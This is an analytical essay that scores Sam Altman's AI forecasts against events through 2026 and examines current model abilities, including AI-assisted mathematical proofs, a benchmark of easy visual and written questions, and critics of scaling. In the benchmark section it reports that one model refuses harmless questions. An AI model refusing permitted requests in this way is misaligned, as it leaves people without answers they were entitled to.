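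Hassabis disagrees with the others about timing. Musk expected AGI in 2026, and Hassabis gives it only even odds by 2030. In January 2026 he called talk of the singularity "very premature", according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), a summary of his Bloomberg interview. In the same interview, he said his forecast for job losses would be "a lot longer" than Amodei's five years.

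Hassabis and Amodei may be closer together on capabilities. If Amodei's probability rises in a straight line from 50 percent in early 2029, the late end of his hunch, to 90 percent in early 2036, it reaches about 60 percent at the end of 2030. On this cautious reading of his numbers, he is only about ten points more confident than Hassabis, though the event he is forecasting may be harder to achieve than AGI. Amodei would probably give a higher figure, given his "very strong chance" within a few years.

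Hassabis and Amodei differ most clearly on continual learning. Hassabis counts it among the unsolved problems. Patel raised the same difficulty with Amodei, using his own video editors as an example. After six months they know his taste and his audience, while a model that does a passable job on the first day doesn't improve in that way. Amodei replied that AI may not need to learn as an employee does, because models already have far more knowledge than any one person and can process days' or weeks' worth of reading while working on a task. He thought these two abilities might be enough for a country of geniuses, though he wasn't sure, and he saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two anyway. If he is wrong on both counts, his date should move later, towards Hassabis's or past it.

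## How have Altman's other forecasts turned out?

Altman's forecasts about what AI would be able to do have mostly come true on time, and scientific discoveries came years earlier than he once expected. His forecasts about how fast companies and schools would change have been less accurate, and he has admitted two mistakes there. But few of his forecasts have reached their target dates, and the main evidence for one of the successes comes from OpenAI.

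### Before 2025

In his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman predicted that within five years, computer programs that can think would read legal documents and give medical advice. Within ten, they would do assembly-line work and perhaps serve as companions. In the decades after that, they would do almost everything, including making new scientific discoveries.

Altman's five-year forecast was right. By the deadline in March 2026, a great many people were asking chatbots about their contracts and symptoms. He was far too cautious about science, though, because he predicted that AI would make new discoveries in the 2030s or later, and one of OpenAI's models disproved the Erdős conjecture in May 2026.

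Altman didn't treat such dates as precise. When the journalist Ezra Klein asked him that year whether intelligent systems would be colonising the universe in 30 years, he replied that timelines were really hard and that it didn't much matter whether it took 10, 30 or 100 years.

Two of his expectations from the next few years were wrong by his own account. At Stanford he admitted that he had expected a redesign of education soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In August 2026 he told the podcaster David Senra that after GPT-4 appeared in 2023 he had expected a rapid shake-up of the software industry, and that he had underestimated the inertia of people and the economy. As an example, he said that although he has Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, he still clicks through his email, copies and pastes, and keeps to-do lists as he has for 20 years. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) summarised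 the interview in *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026). Both count as misses, although his recollections don't show how confident he was at the time.

The end-of-decade deadline first appears in a March 2024 interview, eighteen months before Berlin. Altman expected that by then, or possibly somewhat sooner, there would be "quite capable systems" that people would look at and say, "Wow, that's really remarkable", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. This forecast is too vague to score because it depends on how impressed people feel, and many were already impressed by ChatGPT. In Berlin he kept the deadline but made the forecast stronger, expecting models that do things people cannot. Musk, by contrast, has tended to keep a forecast and move its date.

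Altman's September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* said that superintelligence was possible in a few thousand days, though it might take longer. Soon afterwards he appeared on Y Combinator's podcast *How To Build The Future*, and the episode description turned this into a prediction that superintelligence was "just a few thousand days away". Two thousand days from the essay is March 2030, three thousand is December 2032, and four thousand is the autumn of 2035. The Berlin date is therefore at the early end of the range.

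At an event for start-up founders in June 2025, Altman spoke of "unimaginable super intelligence" in 10 or 20 years (2035 to 2045), unless something went hugely wrong, according to a transcript from The Singju Post. These dates don't necessarily conflict with what he said in Berlin three months later, because a system could pass his Berlin test of superintelligence long before it became unimaginable. But using one word for such different things makes it easy to claim that a forecast came true.

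### Forecasts from 2025 and early 2026

In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI. He gave no date, and the claim can't be checked until someone builds AGI by an agreed definition. In the same post he forecast that in 2025 the first AI agents, systems that carry out tasks rather than just answer questions, might join the workforce and materially change what companies produce.

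The forecast was about half right. Agents that could do real programming work did arrive in 2025, but their effect on companies is much harder to find, even at OpenAI. At the start of 2026, OpenAI's median researcher, ranked by use of coding agents, used them "only in modest amounts", according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August the median researcher used them daily and consumed more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Agents in the research organisation didn't run for more total hours than people worked until June 2026 or later. If agents had not yet transformed a typical research job at a company that makes them, they had probably not done so at an ordinary employer.

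*The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay, contains Altman's best-known timetable: agents that do real intellectual work in 2025, systems that produce novel insights in 2026, and robots that do real-world tasks in 2027. The first item was hardly a forecast, since 2025 was already half over.

The second forecast came true with the Erdős result. The mathematics that followed later in the year makes it hard to argue, as a sceptic might have in May, that finding one counterexample showed little insight. The deadline for the third forecast is the end of 2027.

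In Berlin, Altman forecast that by the end of 2026 there would be models that would look "quite surprising" to someone in September 2025. With a few weeks left, that has already come true. On the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's podcast in December, he said it would be hard to find an expert in AI or mathematics who had foreseen in January what models would be doing by the end of the year. He has an interest in saying so, but one of the hosts said the mathematics professors he had talked to hadn't expected it either, according to a Chinese translation, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026).

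Altman became bolder about AGI after Berlin. In February 2026 he told an audience of student programmers that anyone then in the second year of university would "graduate into a world with AGI in it", according to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026). Those students are due to graduate in mid-2028, two and a half years before the end of 2030 and much closer to Amodei's dates. He also predicted that companies would begin "hiring AI coworkers" within two years. Neither deadline has passed, and the AGI forecast will be hard to judge even in 2028 because he uses the term so loosely.

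### The research intern

OpenAI set two dated goals on a livestream in October 2025. Altman said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). A reporter for The Information described the goals more firmly, as a "very specific prediction" from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that the company would meet both dates.

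On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system able to "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced human a few days. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We now have an AI research intern’* that three weeks later, at the company's developer conference, Altman said "We now have an AI research intern" without mentioning the measurements.

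There is good evidence that agents had become useful to OpenAI's researchers. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Each researcher who ran experiments was running more than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company also had much more computing power. Agents' success rates generally rose between January and July across tasks of several lengths.

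The evidence that they had reached the level of an intern is weaker:

- OpenAI used an AI system to classify whether the agents had succeeded, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. This probably favours tasks with clear answers, and research has many without them.
- Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Tasks of "a few days" are several times longer.
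- High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

Gear Live (2026), a technology site, advised readers to treat the announcement like any case of a company "grading its own homework". More detailed figures followed in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, which means running a trained model.

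The system met the goal as OpenAI defined it, although nobody outside the company evaluated it. It finishes nearly half of its half-day assignments alone, needs steering on longer ones and doesn't choose the research programme. A person who worked this way would still count as an intern, and the system's ability to work around the clock in many copies makes it a valuable one. If the goal had been a system that works alone for several days, these figures would suggest that OpenAI missed it.

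The March 2028 goal is harder because a researcher has to do much of what the intern doesn't, such as deciding which questions are worth asking. OpenAI still describes its target as a system that works under human supervision, and says it is making "strong progress". It also warns that the overall pace of research probably won't increase as much as its figures for code and experiments. As agents take over the easy parts, people spend more of their time on the parts agents can't do, which slows the rest of the research. Computing power may also become a limit.

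### The scorecard

| When | Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | AI reads legal documents and gives medical advice | March 2026 | Met |
| After ChatGPT, by his own later account | Education is redesigned | Soon after November 2022 | Missed |
| After GPT-4, by his own later account | Rapid shake-up of the software industry | Soon after March 2023 | Missed |
| March 2024 | "Quite capable", remarkable systems | End of the decade | Too vague |
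| September 2024 | Superintelligence possible in a few thousand days | From about 2030 | Not due |
| January 2025 | OpenAI knows how to build AGI | No date | Too vague |
| January 2025 | Agents join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Partly met |
| June 2025 | Systems that produce novel insights | End of 2026 | Met |
| June 2025 | Robots that do tasks in the real world | End of 2027 | Not due |
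| September 2025 | Models that would have looked surprising at the time | End of 2026 | Met |
| October 2025 | AI research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| October 2025 | Full AI researcher | March 2028 | Not due |
| February 2026 | Companies begin hiring AI coworkers | February 2028 | Not due |
| February 2026 | AGI before second-year students graduate | Mid-2028 | Not due |

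The four forecasts that came true are all about what AI can do, while the two that failed are about how quickly institutions would respond to it. The partly correct forecast fits this pattern, since agents arrived in 2025 but affected companies later, if at all. Altman seems to expect society to change sooner than it does. His forecasts about capability show no such bias, and in his 2021 essay he predicted that capabilities would arrive later than they did.

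That is mildly encouraging for his forecast of models that do things people cannot. It is less encouraging for his remark about AI doing 30 to 40 percent of the economy's tasks, because the share AI does depends on employers as well as on models.

Four successes don't prove much. A forecaster who is right half the time will get four out of four about once in sixteen tries, and one who is right 70 percent of the time will do it about once in four. The evidence is even weaker because the forecasts weren't independent. The novel insights, the surprising models and the research intern all came from the same burst of progress in 2026, so they are closer to one success than to three.

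He also hedged most of these forecasts with words such as "likely", "may" and "plausible", and made three of the four successful ones no more than nineteen months ahead. The Berlin forecast was for more than five years ahead. Only his 2021 essay made forecasts over a comparable period. He was right about legal and medical advice, but wrong by at least five years about scientific discovery.

### The singularity and 2029

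Altman's language became more dramatic but no more exact in the second half of 2026. In July, he told a podcast that we were already in the singularity and added, "This is the moment", according to The VC Corner's *Sam Altman Says We're Already Living Inside the Singularity*. On the Andreessen Horowitz podcast, released on 6 December, he said he thought people in San Francisco were right that "we are on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*).

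Altman probably uses "singularity" for a feeling that things are moving very fast, since taken literally, his remarks would mean that it had moved from the present into the future in less than five months. Neither remark can be scored, because the singularity has no agreed, measurable threshold, as Sanders (2026) noted in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*.

He was more specific about the next generation of models, which he expected to invent things that were impossible to invent before, given a lot of computing power and some way of feeding results back in. His examples ranged from video games and new chips to space elevators and nanobots. He said the trend seemed certain but the order in which these would come was very unpredictable. He expected big progress in biology and medicine next, but said he had no strong sense of how much waiting for physical experiments would slow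 it down.

In the same conversation, Altman said he couldn't predict even 2029 with confidence. 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), another Chinese translation of the podcast, quotes him as saying that people in 2000 could predict 2020 fairly accurately, and that in 2020 they could still roughly predict 2025. A headline on the same site, 凤凰网's *奥特曼最新预言摊牌* (2026), overstated this as 2029 being completely impossible to predict. Sanders pointed out that Altman wasn't offering 2029 as a deadline for anything.

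Altman overstates how well earlier forecasters did. Few people in 2000 foresaw how central smartphones would become to daily life, and few in 2020 foresaw ChatGPT. Altman himself wrote in 2021 that AI was at least a decade away from making scientific discoveries. The future of AI may always have been about this hard to predict, and Altman may only now be recognizing it.

Still, his view has changed. In *The Gentle Singularity*, according to Whittemore's summary in *Sam Altman on The Singularity*, he argued that the leap from 2020 to 2025 was more implausible than the one from 2025 to 2030, which made 2030 sound fairly easy to imagine. Eighteen months later he was unsure about 2029. He said he had learned from using OpenAI's latest internal models that people's intuitions about what models can and can't do are mostly wrong. A year earlier he would have said that no computer could prove a code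 unbreakable by any amount of computation, but now he had no opinion either way.

Altman's doubts about predicting 2029 don't necessarily undermine his Berlin forecast for 2030, because that forecast set only a minimum. He could be unsure how fast AI will improve and still be confident that even slow progress would reach that minimum. His doubts in December were mostly about how far and how fast AI would go beyond what it can already do, so they barely matter on the weak reading. In the same interview, he said that current models are "obviously capable of net new discovery".

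They matter much more on the middle and strong readings, which are about how far AI will have got by 2030, including in work that depends on the physical world. If Altman has no confident view of 2029, as he says, he can't consistently predict that AI will outperform people at most or almost all work a year later, or rule it out. Anyone who cites him in support of those readings is relying on a confidence he no longer expresses. He has also begun to argue for common limits on how fast AI improves itself, so the date may depend partly on what the companies agree to do.

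Altman may have picked 2029 because of OpenAI's plan, though he didn't give this as his reason. If the company meets its goal of an automated AI researcher in March 2028, then 2029 will be the first full calendar year in which AI does much of the work of improving AI. If that was his reason, the March 2028 goal would be the most informative of his dates still to come. Meeting it would leave almost three years of automated research before the end of 2030, while a long delay would remove much of the case for expecting anything beyond the weak reading by then.

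## What can current models do, and what can they not do?

In Berlin and at Stanford, Altman described AI as ahead of people in some ways and behind in others. In Berlin he said it was weak at things people find easy, and at Stanford he said it was weak at very long tasks that call for judgement. AI has since solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, so his claim that it is ahead in some ways looks stronger than when he made it. The best models now make few mistakes on simple written questions, but they still misread pictures and need help with long pieces of work.

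### The unit distance problem

Altman's example at Stanford was the disproof of a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row make eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid makes 12. A large square grid makes about 2n, because most points have four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair involves two points.

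Erdős found that a finer grid gives more pairs of points one unit apart. Suppose one unit equals √65 grid steps. Since 65 equals both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4², a point's partners are eight steps across and one up, seven across and four up, or at any mirror image of these positions. Most points in a large grid then have 16 partners, which makes nearly 8n pairs. Some longer distances allow more partners per point, but they need a bigger grid.

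The best version of this method gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. As n grows, so does log log n, though extremely slowly, and the exponent approaches 1. Erdős conjectured that the exponent must approach 1 for every arrangement, which would mean that none is much better than the grid. The best proven upper bound, n^(4/3), dates from 1984 and was far too high to show that he was right.

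In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved him wrong. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs. Here δ is a fixed number above zero, so the exponent does not approach 1 as n grows.

The construction starts from the same idea as Erdős's grid. Each grid point can be written as a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. In this system, 65 splits into the factors 2 + i, 2 − i, 3 + 2i and 3 − 2i. Multiplying 2 + i by 3 + 2i gives 4 + 7i. Replacing 3 + 2i with its mirror image, 3 − 2i, gives 8 − i, a different point at the same distance from the centre. More factors allow more swaps, and so more pairs of points the same distance apart.

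The model replaced these numbers with algebraic number fields, which are larger systems with richer symmetries. These fields form lattices in higher-dimensional space, which the model mapped back onto the plane. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the result as a flattened "shadow" that looks nothing like a grid. To show that suitable number fields exist, the model used infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory, which algebraic number theorists knew well but nobody expected to matter for points on a plane.

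The improvement is tiny for any set of points of practical size. The model didn't calculate δ. Nine mathematicians who simplified the proof got about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and one of them, Will Sawin, then increased it to 0.014114, according to Computational Complexity's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026). Even with Sawin's value, the formula guarantees only about 1.5 pairs per point for a trillion points, while the √65 grid gives nearly eight. The new construction gives more pairs only when n is far larger, but mathematicians care because the conjecture was about what happens as n grows without limit.

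OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics; it was a general-purpose model. OpenAI's staff were trying it on a collection of Erdős problems and asked it whether this conjecture was true. Two staff members checked the proof before outside experts did. The outside experts saw the finished proof but only an edited version of the model's reasoning, so they could vouch for the proof more fully than for how the model found it.

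### Was the proof original?

Mathematicians agreed that the result was important but disagreed more about its originality. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first result produced autonomously by AI "that I find exciting in itself", according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). The number theorist Arul Shankar thought it showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming", but had carried out the work like an amazing mathematician.

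Both descriptions fit, because the tools already existed but their use on this problem appears to have been new. Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician who helped write up the proof, said the literature contained very similar ideas that the model hadn't credited. She said it would be malpractice for a human who knew of those ideas not to credit them.

Wood also pointed out that most experts had believed Erdős and spent their time trying to prove him right. If the people who later gathered to study the model's answer had spent the same time looking for a counterexample, she said, they would have found one. If she is right, the model did something humans had not done but could have, which falls short of Altman's prediction that AI will do things humans cannot.

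Her argument is plausible for this problem. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the mathematicians who studied the proof, pointed out that models can work "for longer and in more treacherous waters" without getting overwhelmed. Few people would spend months on an unpromising calculation to refute something they believed. But if Wood's explanation were complete, successes like this should have been fairly rare, because experts are usually right about how a famous problem will turn out. In May, Computational Complexity considered the possibility that a well-known conjecture, a counterexample and ready-made tools had combined in a "perfect storm" that wouldn't recur for a while.

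### Hundreds more results

It happened again within three months. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi reports that an unreleased version of OpenAI's Astra model solved ten open mathematics problems in August, and that finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computing at the prices OpenAI charged for a cheaper model.

On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from across mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that each cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 on average. OpenAI counted 63 percent as full solutions and another 27 percent as solutions of special cases. Within days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, so the model was mostly not refuting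 conjectures that experts had wrongly believed.

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and got 372 results, a success rate of 9 percent, or about 6 percent if only full solutions count. That is remarkable in mathematics, where many specialists would be happy to solve one such problem in a career, but the model still failed on most of the problems.

The results revived the argument about originality. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected comments from mathematicians that week. Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks, borrowed from a distant branch of mathematics, in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He still called the solutions deeply creative. Tim Santens highlighted a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, which he had thought was "complete science fiction".

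On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits the error in a known formula that estimates how many primes there are below any given number. For the roughly 38 billion primes below a trillion, the error can be no more than about a million.

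Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. There is no readable paper, as written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library certified the proof after confirming that it established the right statement and running it through several independent checking programs. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

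The work was much more of a partnership than the disproof of Erdős's conjecture had been. Alpöge spent months guiding Claude. He says he started with an easier version of the question and steered Claude towards a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Williams' *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) reported that on the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, that was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

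Three days later Anthropic released a proof that settled a question from the late 1970s, known as VP versus VNP. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) describes the question as a warm-up for the most famous open question in computer science, whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. The proof concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. The determinant adds some products of these numbers and subtracts others, while the permanent adds them all. For a table with 30 rows, either formula written out in full has about 10³² terms, but a shortcut that students learn gets the determinant in roughly 10,000 steps. The new proof shows that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

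Counts of solved problems can mislead, because some problems listed as open had already been solved. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, the keeper of a popular list of Erdős problems changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved", but people had solved some of these years earlier, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). A December 2026 count, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), largely avoids this error by using famous problems. It ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. The total includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI.

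These discoveries have not yet changed much outside mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which engineers use constantly, but the gain is so slight that he doesn't expect anyone to adopt it soon. He expects practical uses, however, once people understand the ideas behind the proofs.

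### Questions most people can answer

In November 2026, Google researchers tested the other end of the range by giving 18 models the sort of question that people post online when a chatbot gets it embarrassingly wrong (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, *Humanity's First Exam*). One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

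The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four attempts. Four people then tried each question with pen and paper, and it stayed only if at least three got it right. The final test has 136 original questions and three close variants of each, for instance with different names or a different layout. The models answered every question six times, without tools such as web search.

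Kelly and colleagues used these answers to measure how often a model was right on a single try. They also measured the chance that it would get all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The table gives the scores of five of the models, and its last two columns show this stricter measure for two types of question.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right 16 times out of 16 | Mathematical and rule-following questions, 16 out of 16 | Visual questions, 16 out of 16 |
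|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

Small differences on a single try become large ones when a model has to be right every time. Opus trails Astra by less than seven points in the first column and by 29 in the second. Part of its shortfall comes from refusing harmless questions, which Kelly and colleagues count as a failure.

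Astra's errors are also unusually predictable. If it failed at random 2.2 percent of the time, it would get 16 out of 16 only about 70 percent of the time. It did much better because its mistakes are concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Once a business has found a fault like that, it can plan around it. Other models are more erratic. On average, about half of their shortfall came from questions a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong.

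Given the human results, the test doesn't prove that models still can't do what any person can. Individuals answered the final test's questions correctly 90.8 percent of the time, which is below the single-try score of every model in the table except Flash-Lite. This wasn't a fair comparison, since the researchers had discarded the questions people found hardest and built the test from questions that had fooled earlier models. They also never asked a person the same question repeatedly, so nobody knows how many people would get 16 out of 16.

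People and models do fail on different questions, though. Before the researchers discarded any questions, people did best on the visual ones, with 84 percent right, and worst on the mathematical and rule-following ones, with 76 percent. The order was reversed for models. Across narrower categories, the easier a category was for people, the harder it tended to be for models. People were worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects was among the easiest categories for people and among the hardest for models.

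### Why are their abilities so uneven?

One reason is that some answers are easy to check. Developers train reasoning models partly by having them attempt each problem many times and rewarding the successful attempts. A program can tell whether code runs or whether a proof in Lean is valid, so a model can practise on huge numbers of these problems without a person marking its work. Nobody has a comparable program for judging whether an advertising campaign was well planned or a manager handled a dispute wisely. The results may take months to appear, and people may still disagree about them.

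Checking also helps after training. A mathematician can ask a model 4,000 questions, discard thousands of failures and keep 372 results, because a problem needs only one valid proof. An accountant can't do this, because every client needs a correct tax return and finding the wrong ones may take as long as preparing them. Errors also add up over long jobs. If a model gets each of 50 steps right 98 percent of the time, it will finish without a mistake only about 36 percent of the time, unless it notices and corrects its errors. This is why a model can be risky to use for routine office work even if it can solve a problem that experts had failed to solve for 80 years.

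Misperceiving images is a second cause, and probably the main one in Humanity's First Exam. An AI system that Kelly and colleagues used to classify the wrong answers attributed about 73 percent of them to this cause, and a second AI system attributed 72 percent. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting. More than half of the counting errors were off by one or had a single wrong element.

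More reasoning does little to improve performance on visual questions. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its 16-out-of-16 score on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent, but its score on visual questions fell only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent. This is probably because a model can check a calculation by working through it again, but if it sees only seven of the eight keys on a ring, further reasoning starts from the wrong number.

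Familiarity can also mislead models. In about 8 percent of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or gave the usual answer to a well-known puzzle even though the researchers had changed a crucial detail. People also make this mistake. Of the four people asked about an event that never happened, three named a real treaty instead.

Memory probably matters more for long work than for these short questions. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. The model can use what it reads during a task and keep notes, but it doesn't build up skill from month to month as a new employee does. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory because of this limitation, which Hassabis and Amodei disagree about.

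The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits this explanation, though one case can't establish it. Claude contributed a crucial idea, but Alpöge chose the direction and kept the project moving over several months. OpenAI's researchers and their agents divide the work in a similar way. Long projects demand both memory and judgement, so it is hard to tell how much of this reliance on people is due to limited memory and how much to a lack of training in judgement.

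### Do Altman's accounts still hold?

Altman's remark in Berlin that AI can't do "a lot of things that humans could do easily" is out of date for short written questions. The best model gets nearly all of them right, including ones written to trick models. The remark still holds for some questions about pictures and for physical work. Altman also expected people to supply the "insight, creativity, ingenuity". They often do, but most of the October results came from a single prompt, so people supplied little beyond the question.

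His Stanford account has proved more accurate. Models have moved even further ahead of people in mathematics, and they still need supervision on long projects. The length of the tasks they can finish is growing quickly, so this weakness may not last. But long projects depend on consistency, and Kelly and colleagues cite research showing that the consistency of AI agents has improved more slowly than their accuracy.

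The weak reading of Altman's 2030 forecast, that AI does some important things no human can do, has already come true. Wood's objection might explain the Erdős result, but it can't plausibly explain why 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems were solved in six months, most of them with no change in mathematicians' tools except AI. People might have solved them all eventually, but generations of specialists had tried and failed, which is about the strongest evidence we could ever have that humans can't do something.

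In Berlin, Altman described superintelligence as making discoveries that humans "cannot make on their own". The Riemann proof meets that description even though a person guided the work, because Alpöge needed Claude to finish it.

The stricter test of the weak reading requires results in two unrelated fields. Mathematics easily provides one. VP versus VNP belongs to computer science and Navier–Stokes to the study of fluids, but both results are proofs, so they show the same ability. A discovery in biology or chemistry would be different, because a model can't confirm it by checking the logic and someone has to run an experiment.

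## Did researchers who doubted scaling hold AI back?

As Altman said at Stanford, several well-known critics were wrong about what large language models would never do. He also complained that their doubts slowed the field, but there is much less evidence for that. The critics' remaining objections mostly concern the physical world and work whose results are hard to check, and the mathematics of autumn 2026 doesn't refute them.

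### Altman's argument

Altman told the Stanford students that scientists had been too certain about what scaling would not produce. He said other people followed the graphs, which showed models improving steadily as they grew, and the results proved the doubters wrong. Some still can't concede, he said, because they have tied their identity to a position and keep it even when the data contradicts it, according to The Decoder.

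Altman admitted that he has no theory of why scale works. His confidence therefore rests on a trend that has held so far, which is a good reason to expect more progress next year but a weaker one to expect it in 2030. He also accepted that robots need world models, a large part of what his best-known critic, Yann LeCun, has been saying.

The remark about identity has no bearing on who is right, and it could apply to Altman too, since his company depends on scaling. LeCun also has money at stake. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, reported that LeCun was raising $1 billion for his own company while warning that AI laboratories faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised prices. It is fairer to judge both men by their predictions than by their motives.

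### What the doubters predicted

Experts in general were too cautious in forecasting AI's progress with language. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016 about when AI would reach various milestones. They expected it to write high-school essays by 2026, but students were already handing in essays written by ChatGPT by early 2023.

LeCun made a bolder claim on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, saying that a model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that when you push a table, an object on it moves too. He thought this was too obvious for anyone to write down. Chatbots were getting his example right within about a year. People had discussed it online by then, so a model could have read the answer. But the best models now get nearly all written trick questions right, including new ones, so that can't be the whole explanation.

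In 2023 LeCun argued that errors accumulate as a model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time. If each token has a one-in-1,000 chance of introducing an error the model can't recover from, a 10,000-token answer has about a one-in-22,000 chance of being correct.

LeCun's arithmetic is correct, but his assumption that a model can't recover from a mistake turned out to be wrong. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens and go back to correct mistakes. His argument still has some force for long office jobs, where the model gets no signal that it has made a mistake.

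In March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". It argued that scaling would not lead to AGI and that the field needed new architectures, or basic network designs. Marcus recalls in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* that Altman ridiculed the essay. The essay's claim about AGI is still undecided, but its title was wrong, because models have improved enormously since 2022.

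Marcus (2023) wrote in *Math is hard* that LLMs don't truly understand multiplication, no matter how much data they are trained on. He was discussing a two-billion-parameter model that still made mistakes after training on 50 million arithmetic records. He pointed out that the product of 47,323 and 19,223 is always 909,690,029, so an answer that is only close is still wrong.

That was a fair criticism of a model that answers without working through the steps. A modern model can write out long multiplication or run a short program, so anyone who concluded in 2023 that LLMs would stay bad at arithmetic was wrong. Marcus can reply that more data alone didn't solve the problem.

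Marcus's business forecasts have done better. In 2023 he predicted that OpenAI would lose its lead, that no company would have much of a technical advantage, and that price wars would make profits scarce. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) judges that all this has happened, and he is clearly right about competition and prices. But a technology can improve quickly and still be a poor investment, so these successes aren't evidence against scaling as a way to make models more capable.

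### Did doubt slow the field?

The best evidence for Altman's complaint is his own recollection. The Stanford Daily reported that in February 2026 he told student programmers that betting on scale was "incredibly unpopular" in 2014, and that many researchers thought AGI was "100 years away" and expected existing methods to stop improving. He was describing attitudes from before OpenAI was founded at the end of 2015.

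The 2016 survey partly supports him. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within about 45 years, and a 50% chance that they would automate every job within about 120. A forecast of a century was therefore respectable, though it wasn't the usual answer to the question about tasks, which is the closest to AGI.

An unpopular idea can still progress quickly if somebody funds it. Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, donors pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015 (though it received much less), and Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI calculated in 2018 that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown about 300,000-fold since 2012. Researchers were therefore running large experiments, although much of that computing power went into playing games rather than into language.

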